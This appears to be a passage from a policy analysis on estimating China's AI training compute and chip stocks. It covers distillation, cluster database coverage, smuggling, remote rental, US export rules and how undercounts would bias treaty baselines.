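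If the institute is right, estimating a Chinese model's compute from undistilled models would give a figure about four times too high. This factor is only a rough guide, because the institute had little evidence to calibrate its estimate, mainly results such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1, and because the sixteenfold advantage refers to the companies' total computing rather than to single training runs.

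Others doubt that distillation helps so much. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that data from frontier models gives a student model a very good start at reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Chan, in testimony to a House committee, says that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the campaigns Anthropic described had a very mixed impact, although distillation can help a lot in a particular area. If they are right and Chinese laboratories get most of their gains from their own reinforcement learning, imputation would overstate the laboratories' compute by less, and the usual formula would understate it by more because it leaves out that reinforcement learning.

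The size of the error must also differ between companies. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. Some American developers distil too. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Dividing every Chinese estimate by four would therefore be wrong for ByteDance and would leave errors in the American figures. The right correction may also shrink over time. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

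### What the usual formula leaves out

Even when a developer publishes a model's parameter and token counts, the formula normally covers only pre-training. Reinforcement learning is now the most important omission for an individual model. Qian, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of how OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute is divided. In this estimate, post-training's share rises from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent by late 2026, while pre-training's falls from 67 to 7 percent. Pre-training would thus fall from 93 to 11 percent of the compute used for both stages.

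Multiplying every Chinese estimate by nine would be a mistake, though, because the shares describe two American companies' entire operations and the last ones are projections. Chinese developers probably do less post-training, since Qian says China's industry for post-training data is at a very early stage. For DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, reinforcement learning added at most 3 percent to V3's compute. A 2026 model could fall anywhere between these cases. If its developer used as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, the formula would give half the true total.

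Generating synthetic data can also add to the total compute. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so a developer that generated all its training tokens with a model of the same size, and kept every one, would add a third to the total. If it kept only one in ten, generation would take more than three times as much compute as training. Interconnects describes how developers use a lot of computation to get a few good tokens. They can also generate tokens with someone else's model, in which case the computation may take place abroad.

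Failed runs and experiments don't count toward the released model's compute, but they were part of the work that used most of the research computing budget at the companies Denain and Wu studied. Experiments are therefore the first concern when estimating a country's total AI computation, while reinforcement learning is the concern when checking whether a single 2026 model passed a threshold.

### Ceilings from chips, time and money

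A developer's hardware provides another check on an estimate, because a training run cannot use more compute than the chips can perform in the time available. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. In nine months, 10,000 H800s at 35 percent utilisation could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a higher estimate for a company known to have only that many chips would be suspect.

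This check is less reliable when companies rent chips abroad, because a ceiling based only on chips in China would be too low for them. Tencent rents from Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

A developer's spending can also put a ceiling on its training compute. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about price and utilisation, the imputed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GLM-4-Plus would have cost between $43 million and $202 million. Zhipu paid outside providers $216 million for all its research computing in the year from July 2024. GLM-4-Plus came out in August 2024, so most of its cost fell before that year, when Zhipu was presumably spending less. The imputed figure therefore looks high, but it remains possible because the accounts omit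 the cost of Zhipu's own equipment.

### Every method on one model: Qwen3-Max

Alibaba released Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and kept its weights closed. Alibaba Cloud says the model has over 1 trillion parameters and was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens. Alibaba didn't disclose the number of active parameters, the training chips, the GPU-hours or the cost.

Qwen3-Max's missing active parameter count has to be estimated from similar models. The Decoder reports that Qwen3-Max uses the same architecture as the rest of the Qwen3 series, whose 235-billion-parameter model activates 22 billion parameters, or 9.4 percent. Alibaba's later Qwen3.8-Max activates 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters, or 4 percent, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Moonshot's Kimi K2, which is about the same size as Qwen3-Max, activates 3.2 percent.

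Without a full set of curves, an estimate from test scores has to rely on the models with the nearest scores on the Capabilities Index. Epoch AI gives Qwen3-Max a score of 145.3. Kimi K2 Thinking and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B score almost the same, and xAI's Grok 4 scores two points higher.

The only basis for a ceiling is Alibaba's plan to invest about $50 billion in AI over three years, which McGuinness describes in *Qwen Goes to the Max*. A third of that would have bought about 520,000 chips at $32,000 each, the average price SemiAnalysis gives for DeepSeek's chips. The last row of the table assumes that all of them were used for one run for nine months at 35 percent utilisation.

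| Method | Assumption | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 3.2% active, as in Kimi K2 | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Parameters and tokens | 4% active, as in Qwen3.8-Max | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| Parameters and tokens | 9.4% active, as in Qwen3-235B | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI's database | Labelled "Speculative" | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Test scores | Same compute as the two closest Chinese models | 4.2 to 4.8 × 10^24 |
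| Test scores | Same compute as Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| Spending ceiling | A third of Alibaba's budget | 4 × 10^27 |

The estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand and don't deserve equal weight. The ceiling is nearly 300 times Epoch AI's figure, too high to be useful. The estimates based on test scores differ by a factor of a hundred, depending on whether Qwen3-Max is compared with Chinese models or with Grok 4. The lower estimate is probably too low, because both Chinese models reason before answering and the version of Qwen3-Max that Epoch AI tested doesn't. Distillation may have raised any of these scores, though not through the 2026 campaigns that Anthropic described, which came after Qwen3-Max's release.

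The estimates based on parameter and token counts differ by only a factor of three. The reported architecture best supports the highest estimate, so Qwen3-Max probably passed 10^25 FLOP even before any reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's figure corresponds to about 69 billion active parameters, which is plausible. The figure's "Speculative" label allows for far more error than uncertainty about the active parameter count justifies. If Alibaba published that count, outsiders could estimate Qwen3-Max's pre-training compute about as well as they can for an open-weight model.

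## How much of China's AI hardware do the trackers see?

The accuracy of a ceiling based on hardware depends on the count of chips, and the public count for China is poor. At the end of 2024, Epoch AI's cluster database contained about a fifth of the computing performance that IDC, a market research firm, attributed to China. The database contained almost none of the chips that ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly bought. Estimates from 2026 put the country's total at two to three million H100e, but they rely on sales figures, court cases and guesses about demand, so they don't show where most of the chips are.

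### Building and testing the list

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes how Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues compiled the database. They searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", taking twelve days of results at a time from January 2019 to March 2025. They used a language model to extract the names and chip counts of any clusters from more than 20,000 web pages. This produced about 2,500 candidates, which they checked by hand. They also used Epoch AI's model database and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in mainland China and Hong Kong. The final list has 501 clusters from 2019 to 2025.

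With no complete list to test theirs against, the researchers compared it with four partial measures:

| Compared with | Share recorded, all countries | Share recorded, China |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced up to the end of 2024 | 9–13% | H800 and A800: under 1.5%; H20: none |
| Chips that eight companies reportedly held | 14–16% | ByteDance: 3%; Tencent: none |
| IDC's total for computing performance | No comparable total | 10–20% each year, 2020–2024 |
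| The 25 largest known training runs | 12 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

The database includes very few of the AI chips in China. Nvidia sold at least 200,000 H800s and A800s there, and the database had about 2,000. DeepSeek's reported cluster for V3 had 2,048 H800s, so that one cluster may account for the whole figure. The database had none of the roughly one million H20s. Pilz and colleagues found 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek probably owned, but left them out of the analysis because they couldn't tell whether the chips were all in one place.

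ByteDance had reportedly bought 310,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, and the database listed 8,000 of them. Tencent had reportedly bought 230,000 in 2024 alone. Coverage for the two companies combined was 1.5 percent, against 17 to 21 percent for the six American companies in the same comparison. American coverage was also uneven, and the database listed none of the chips belonging to Amazon's cloud business. The researchers couldn't verify any of the company totals.

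Coverage of China looks much better on the other two measures. The Chinese systems on the list added up to 14 percent of IDC's total in 2020, 12 percent in 2021, 13 percent in 2022, 10 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024. The researchers found a plausible cluster for nearly two-thirds of the largest Chinese training runs, compared with about half of the largest runs worldwide. They concluded that their coverage of China and the United States was similar.

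### How both results can be true

The chip comparisons only include clusters whose chip type is known. Chinese owners often announce a cluster's total performance without saying which chips it uses. These clusters count towards the comparison with IDC but not towards the tally of H800s or H20s. The researchers found two Tencent clusters with neither a known performance nor a known chip type, so they are excluded from all of these comparisons.

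Coverage probably also depends on who owns the hardware. Pilz and colleagues think their list covers government systems much better than company ones, because governments are more open about their projects. If that is also true in China, the list includes a good share of the state's computing centres and very few of the clusters where ByteDance and Tencent train models. A national coverage figure of 20 percent would then be a poor guide to the list's coverage of the hardware behind China's leading models.

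A difference in method weakens the finding that coverage is similar in the two countries. The researchers found no reliable total for American computing performance to compare with IDC's total for China, so they compared a performance-based figure for China with chip-based and company-based figures elsewhere. When both countries are measured the same way, by reported company holdings, coverage is far lower for China.

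China's better score on training runs comes from unconfirmed matches. Of the 16 Chinese matches, the researchers class only four as covered by reports separate from the run itself. Another four are clusters they knew about only because of the run, so those matches are circular. The other eight are clusters that the developer could have used, with no confirmation that it did, and six of those are for Alibaba's Qwen models. Worldwide, the corresponding numbers are six, three and three. None of China's three largest runs (GLM-4-Plus, Doubao-pro and GLM-4) has a match.

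### How far to trust IDC's total

The 10 to 20 percent figure depends on IDC's totals being right. Comparing the growth in those totals with what is known about chip supplies is one way to test them.

In 2023 IDC's total for China rose by 1.57 × 10^20 FLOP/s, the 16-bit speed of about 159,000 H100s. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count every chip available to China, estimates that Chinese buyers legally bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before the US restricted both in October 2023. Together those chips equal about 155,000 H100s, close to the rise IDC reported.

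In 2024 the total rose by the equivalent of about 311,000 H100s. A million H20s would account for 150,000 of these. Some of the rest are Huawei's Ascend chips, the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, but estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites a report that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs that year, equivalent to about 76,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis estimates 507,000 Ascend chips, mostly 910Bs, which would be equivalent to about 193,000 H100s if all were 910Bs. Adding the H20s gives the equivalent of 226,000 to 343,000 H100s.

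IDC's growth figures therefore look plausible, though this test is rough because it ignores Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei. The figures also appear to include few smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 159,000 H100e for 2024. If IDC missed all of those, the database's coverage in 2024 was 17 percent rather than 20. However, IDC presumably counts systems below the database's minimum size, and leaving them out of the total would make coverage somewhat higher.

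The official total of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 is only 9 percent above IDC's 725 for the end of 2024, although IDC's figure grew 74 percent during 2024. The two totals probably don't measure the same things, so neither can be used to confirm the other.

### Why Chinese clusters are hard to record

Chinese announcements often give a performance figure without specifying whether it is for 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, so the equivalent number of H100s is uncertain by a factor of two. Some owners give the number of server racks, which is hard to convert to a number of chips.

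The conversion to H100e also distorts the comparison. In March 2025 the recorded Chinese systems had a combined 16-bit speed of 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s, equal to about 192,000 H100s, but Pilz and colleagues list them as 110,000 H100e. To get H100e, they divide each system's speed in the lowest-precision format its chips support by the H100's 8-bit speed. A system with only a 16-bit figure therefore counts for half as much as it would if 16-bit speeds were compared. This is probably why China's total shrinks so much while the American total barely changes, at 850,000 H100e or about 920,000 H100s by 16-bit speed. Recorded American capacity is 7.7 times China's in H100e and 4.8 times by 16-bit speed.

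Regional computing zones in China sometimes publish one total for several separate sites. The researchers exclude likely duplicates and entries that aren't clearly a single cluster. This prevents double counting but can leave out real hardware, so any error is likely to be an undercount.

The researchers lost another source in 2022, when Chinese owners stopped taking part in the Top500, presumably to avoid scrutiny and US sanctions. The ranking, which has existed since 1993, relies on owners to submit their own results. An entry usually includes the number of processor cores in a system's AI chips, which the researchers could divide by the cores per chip to get a chip count. The loss is limited because the ranking tests 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training doesn't use, and cloud companies everywhere have little reason to participate.

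Chinese owners have reason to fear sanctions. Announcements of new supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s often led the US government to blacklist the organisations involved, including the computer maker Sugon and several national supercomputing centres. An owner may want to avoid attention even if it bought its chips legally.

Pilz and colleagues nevertheless think that secrecy hasn't reduced their coverage. They added fewer Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022 but more again for 2024, and the share of IDC's total that they cover didn't fall over the period. This is reasonable evidence that their coverage of hardware known to IDC has held up, but the comparison can't reveal hardware hidden from both them and IDC.

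The researchers withhold identifying details of Chinese clusters and share their method for finding them only on request, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had been redacted or replaced with malware. This may keep the sources available for future updates, but it prevents readers from checking the Chinese entries or seeing which kinds of site the search would miss. A lack of information also led the Federal Reserve to leave China out of its chart of planned clusters.

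### Estimating smuggled chips

Analysts who want a national total now mostly estimate how many chips reached China rather than use lists of clusters, as Epoch AI does in its customs analysis. Trade records can also reveal smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

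Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling from all countries in two ways. The first adds up alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which come to almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of this: an alleged scheme by employees of the server maker Supermicro, and chips imported by the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed that were apparently missing from its data centres. Epoch AI then adjusts for undetected smuggling and for allegations that may be false or overstated. It assumes investigators have found about a quarter of the total, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

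The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers that journalists found inside China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. Its median is 700,000. Combining the two methods gives 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

ChinaTalk's earlier estimate was 452,000 H100e. It differs from Epoch AI's largely because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips belonged to Nvidia's powerful Blackwell generation. The two estimates agree more closely on the number of chips, but they don't independently support each other, because both build on a 2024 study by CNAS.

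### Estimating the national total

ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate is about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. It includes legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese companies use remotely abroad. Legal imports, at about 460,000, are the best documented because the American sellers publish accounts. The estimates for smuggling and remote access are the weakest.

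The companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, starts from what Chinese AI services need:

1. Answering users' queries and similar work takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. If deployed chips are busy 55 percent of the time, this requires 431,000.
3. Training requires another 128,000, based on V3's reported GPU-hours, raised by half for suspected under-reporting and scaled up to the rest of the industry.
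4. The total is about 558,000. If only 20 percent of all China's chips are in operation at any time, the country has 2.8 million.

The two analysts didn't compare results until they had finished, but the match is still weak evidence because the last step of the demand-side estimate multiplies the result by five, based on a 20 percent figure that comes from conversations and common estimates. The article allows a range of 10 to 30 percent, which would put the total from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The second step already allows for idle chips, so the fourth may count some of that idleness twice.

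The various totals look inconsistent mainly because they cover different dates and places:

| Estimate | What it covers | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster database, March 2025 | Recorded clusters in China | 110,000 |
| IDC, end of 2024 | 16-bit performance in China | About 733,000 (converted) |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Smuggled chips only | 660,000 |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | All compute in China, implied by its smuggling share | About 2 million |
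| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Chips in China and chips used remotely abroad | 2.8 million |

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk nearly agree on how much hardware is in China itself. Epoch AI describes 660,000 as roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk attributed more than a third of its 2.8 million to remote access, which leaves less than 1.9 million inside the country.

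IDC's lower figure can also be reconciled with these estimates. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, mostly the stronger 910C, and together they would be equivalent to about 550,000 H100s. Adding that and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips to IDC's 733,000 gives about 1.95 million. The analysts rely on some of the same reports, so a mistake about Huawei's output or the scale of smuggling would probably affect several of these totals.

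### What satellites show at Horinger

Satellite images can confirm that a site exists and roughly when it began operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023. The analysts judged that the first building was operating by June 2025, because coloured streaks showed that some of its cooling fans were turning. They waited longer to count another building, which had its cooling towers by March 2026, because a crane still stood over it and no water vapour was visible. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with an estimated 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of power for computing.

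The number of chips is less certain than the number of buildings. Epoch AI believes the site uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips. 170 megawatts could run about 120,000 H100s under the server overhead factor that Pilz and colleagues use, so an analyst who assumed the site used Nvidia chips would overstate its capacity by almost half. Epoch AI also assumes that about 76 percent of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. If every rack were full, the estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100e.

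Horinger has only about 4 percent of the 2 million H100e that Epoch AI's figures imply for China. To find the rest by satellite, trackers would have to identify roughly 24 more sites of the same size, or many more smaller ones. Satellite images are therefore good for checking a known site, but they can't yet provide a national total. Images of China also can't show the chips that Chinese companies use in other countries.

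### Chips rented abroad

Renting became common because US rules stopped companies headquartered in China from buying the best chips but appeared to let them rent time on those chips elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres opened there to serve Chinese customers. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that many Chinese laboratories trained models in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia.

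If a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia on chips that an American cloud company owns, the public records would place the run in three countries:

| Record | What decides the country | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model database | Developer | China |
| Cluster and data-centre databases | Location of the chips | Malaysia |
| Epoch AI's ownership database | Owner of the chips | United States |
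| ChinaTalk's national total | User of the chips | China |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* states that it tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, so its American entry would be correct. The entry would be different if the owner were Chinese. Alibaba Cloud has six data centres in Malaysia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, and chips it owns there would be Chinese by owner but Malaysian by location. Someone who combined these databases could easily count the same chips twice or leave them out of China's total.

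Estimates of how much compute China rents have changed quickly. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published after the new US rule in November 2026, uses a revised model that lowers the estimated rented share of China's compute from more than a third to about a fifth. UA.News cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress that the share would be 24 percent by the end of 2026 and 31 percent a year later, with about three-quarters of the rented capacity in Southeast Asia.

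For large training runs the share is probably higher, because rented clusters tend to be bigger and use better chips. ChinaTalk puts the share at a third of the compute that China could use for its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100e. If that 1.2 million is a fifth or less of everything China uses, the total is now at least 6 million H100e, more than double the April figure. New hardware could explain some of the increase, but a jump that large in seven months shows how much these totals depend on the model used to estimate them.

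### The US restrictions of November 2026

A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre if they know it gives companies headquartered in China, or owned by a parent there, more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to customers from Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across them. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

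The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. ChinaTalk converts this to about 760 H100s, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both figures can be right because Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast as H100s. A cluster of 760 H100s is small by current standards, but at 40 percent utilisation it could complete a run the size of V3's pre-training in about four months.

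The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the US. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the limit on Chinese customers applies to data centres anywhere in the world. But ChinaTalk interprets it as not yet covering those inside the United States, which would still let a Chinese company rent chips in Virginia.

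The rule may not last in this form. BIS had previously advised that selling computing as a service was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had supported a bill giving it authority over remote access. The House passed that bill in January, but BIS issued the rule without waiting for the bill to become law. Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures. ChinaTalk doubts that the US Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. Earlier in November, Nvidia had set its own limit, telling data-centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies (Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*).

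The rule's licence applications and customer checks would give the US government much better information about who rents what, though the government may not publish any of it. Public sources could become less informative. BIS now claims that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, so a data centre that once advertised a Chinese customer has reason to stop. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese companies are exploring ways to rent in the US and Europe through local firms without obvious ties to China, which would make the real user harder to identify.

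If the rule works, more Chinese training will move onto Huawei chips in China. DeepSeek is already training its next flagship model, V5, on them, according to people who spoke to Hindustan Times. Such runs would be easier to assign to a country because the developer, the chips and their owner would all be in China. But China is also the country where public databases have the most trouble finding clusters.

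## How would undercounting China bias a treaty baseline?

An undercount could help or hurt China, depending on whether the treaty cuts recorded capacity, caps total capacity, limits single training runs or limits growth. The effect also depends on how much the same databases miss in other countries.

### National shares

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the United States' share of the computing performance in the cluster database in March 2025 at about 75 percent and China's at about 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for all other countries. These shares are accurate if the database records the same fraction of each country's computing performance. If that fraction differs between countries, an analyst can correct the shares by dividing each country's recorded performance by the fraction recorded and recalculating the percentages.

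| Coverage of China | Coverage of everyone else | China's true share | US true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 15% | 75% |
| 10% | 20% | 26% | 65% |
| 20% | 10% | 8% | 81% |

In the second row, China's 15 units become 150, America's 75 become 375 and the others' 10 become 50, so China has 150 of 575 units.

All three rows are consistent with the study's finding that the database covers 10 to 20 percent of the hardware in both China and the United States. Because each country's coverage could fall anywhere in that range, China's share could be anywhere from 8 to 26 percent. Coverage of individual companies looks much more uneven, at 1.5 percent for ByteDance and Tencent and about 19 percent for six American companies. Applying those two rates to whole countries would give China 69 percent of the total. But Epoch AI estimates in its customs analysis that only about 10 percent of the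 compute added since 2022 is in China, so the coverage of ByteDance and Tencent can't be typical of the country.

One cluster can also change the shares substantially. xAI's Colossus, the fastest system in the database, was slightly faster than all the recorded Chinese systems combined. If the search had missed one Chinese cluster of that size, adding it would raise China's share to about 28 percent.

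The choice of baseline year could matter even more. China's recorded share rose from about 20 percent at the start of 2019 to about 40 percent at the start of 2022, then fell to 15 percent. The researchers don't know whether the peak was real. Unusually good coverage of China probably doesn't explain it, because the database held only 12 percent of IDC's total for China at the end of 2021, compared with 20 percent three years later. If the peak wasn't real, the database was probably missing more American hardware than usual.

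The same arithmetic applies to training compute, but nobody has published a coverage rate for Chinese models, so nobody can make the correction. The result would depend mostly on a handful of models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, calculated that models within a factor of ten of the year's largest accounted for 90 percent of the training compute in Epoch AI's notable models for 2023. Google's Gemini Ultra alone accounted for 37 percent. Finding one very large Chinese model might double the national total, which a hundred small ones would barely change.

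### Growth

When a database's coverage of a country improves, the country appears to grow faster than it really did. Recorded growth is real growth multiplied by the change in coverage. The figures for Chinese clusters show the effect in both directions, if IDC's totals are right:

| Period | Recorded performance multiplied by | IDC's total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
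| 2023 to 2024 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 2020 to 2024, average per year | 1.9 | 1.8 |

In 2024 coverage of China doubled from 10 to 20 percent, so the recorded growth factor was twice the real one. The year before, coverage had fallen, and recorded growth was too low. Over four years the errors mostly cancelled out, which is a good reason not to base a treaty on a single year's change.

Coverage in Epoch AI's data-centre database may have jumped more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, estimates that the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 45 percent. The two figures may not be comparable, because the first counts chips and the second measures computing capacity. If coverage did triple, recorded capacity would have tripled even with no new construction.

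The effect on training runs is harder to judge. Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading Chinese models grew 2.9-fold a year from late 2021, against 4.8-fold elsewhere. A constant undercount can't explain the difference, because recording every Chinese model at half its true compute would lower the trend line without changing its slope. Coverage would have to worsen over time. To produce the whole gap, the recorded compute of the leading Chinese models would have to go from accurate in October 2021 to about a fifth of the true figure in January 2025. Longer delays in adding models to the database could explain some of that, but probably not a factor of five, given how much attention the biggest Chinese releases get.

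The choice of trend line is a more serious problem. Two fits to the Chinese data scored almost equally well on Epoch AI's statistical tests. If Epoch had used the best-scoring fit for each group, the growth rates would have been 3.5-fold a year for China and 4.3-fold elsewhere. Over three years, those rates would widen the gap between the two groups less than twofold, while the rates Epoch chose would widen it 4.5-fold. A treaty that set permitted growth from past trends would therefore depend heavily on a technical decision that few negotiators would notice. The rates also describe the largest single models, so they don't show how fast either side's total training compute grew.

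### Who gains under four kinds of rule

Suppose a country has 100 units of computing capacity and the databases record 20 of them.

| Treaty rule | What it means for this country | Who gains from the undercount |
|---|---|---|
| Cut recorded capacity by 30 percent | It gives up 6 units and keeps 94 | The undercounted country |
| Cap all capacity at 70 percent of the recorded figure | It must go down to 14 units, an 86 percent reduction | Its rival |
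| Limit every training run to the same size | It has the same limit as everyone else | Neither, unless unrecorded runs escape inspection |
| Let recorded capacity grow by 20 percent a year | It uses up the whole allowance if coverage rises from 20 to 24 percent | Its rival, while coverage is improving |

The first two rules both require a 30 percent cut, but they treat the 80 unrecorded units differently. The first rule lets the country keep using them legally, while the second bans them. The ban matters only if inspectors find the units. If they find none, the country gives up 6 units and keeps 94, as it would under the first rule, but it is violating the treaty.

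Unequal coverage also changes the balance between countries. If databases recorded 10 percent of China's hardware and 20 percent of America's, recorded capacities of 15 and 75 units would represent true capacities of 150 and 375. Cutting only the recorded hardware by 30 percent would reduce China's true capacity by 3 percent and America's by 6 percent. Capping each country's total capacity at 70 percent of its recorded amount would leave China with 10.5 units and the United States with 52.5, doubling the American advantage from 2.5:1 to 5:1.

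An overcount would make a cap looser. If the record showed 143 units for a country that really had 100, a cap at 70 percent of the record would require no cut. Counting an American base model again under the Chinese firm that adapted it would also inflate China's training baseline, though probably by much less.

A fixed limit on each training run doesn't depend on national totals, so an undercount can't change what any country is allowed to do, but it can still mislead the people enforcing the limit. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. They expected 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold and 45 to 148 above the higher one by the end of 2028. They consider their median forecasts closer to a lower bound because the data leave out models that don't count as notable. If the data also lack Chinese models, a treaty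 body that used these forecasts to plan its staffing would have too few inspectors.

They also looked at a moving limit, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 models each year. This limit depends only on the database entry for the largest run, so missing Chinese runs would not change it as long as American developers train the largest models.

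Limits on annual growth would have produced errors in both directions in recent years. Under a 50 percent limit, China would have appeared to comply in 2023, when its recorded performance rose 21 percent but IDC's total rose 60 percent. Under a 100 percent limit, China would have appeared to break the treaty in 2024, although IDC's total rose only 74 percent. A rule that limited all capacity to 120 percent of the recorded baseline would work like the cap, and the country with 100 units would have to shrink to 24.

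### Hiding and inflating before the baseline date

Governments would know the rule before the baseline date and have time to change the figures. If the treaty cuts only recorded capacity by 30 percent, a country keeps an extra 0.3 units for every unit it hides. If the treaty caps all capacity at 70 percent of the record, a country can keep another 0.7 units for every extra unit it declares. Under a 20 percent annual growth limit, each extra unit declared raises the next year's limit by 1.2 units. The last two rules reward buying chips early, counting broken ones and declaring unfinished clusters complete. A treaty meant to slow AI development could therefore speed up construction in the months before it took effect.

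If the baseline came from public trackers, a government could change its country's figure without deceiving an inspector. The cluster database depends heavily on company announcements, so the government could ask companies to publicise their clusters or keep quiet about them. Companies may not cooperate, since they have their own reasons to impress investors or avoid sanctions.

China would have to decide whether to declare its smuggled chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 2 million H100e in the country, of which 660,000 were smuggled. Suppose that China declared only the other 1.34 million, and that a treaty capped all capacity at 70 percent of the declared figure. The cap would be about 940,000 H100e, less than half of what China had. Declaring everything would raise the cap to 1.4 million, but China would have to admit to hardware that the United States says it should not possess, and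 investigators could use the declaration to trace the sellers. It is hard to predict whether China would choose the higher baseline or protect its suppliers, and the choice might depend on whether Washington promised not to use the declaration against them.

### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

At least one detailed proposal avoids national baselines. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work on AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that considers such AI likely to cause human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats the same limits, which are much lower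 than the sizes that interest most trackers:

| What the draft covers | Limit | What public trackers cover |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs it prohibits | Above 10^24 FLOP | Epoch AI searches for models above 10^23 |
| Further training of older models that it prohibits | Above 10^23 FLOP | Most models have no separate figure |
| Training runs that need approval | Above 10^22 FLOP | Nobody attempts a full list below 10^23 |
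| Clusters that countries must register | Above 16 H100e | The cluster database starts at 1,000 H100e |

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* starts from the uncertainty about how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and the draft agreement sets its limits conservatively for that reason. The limits don't depend on past national totals, so undercounting China wouldn't give either country a larger allowance.

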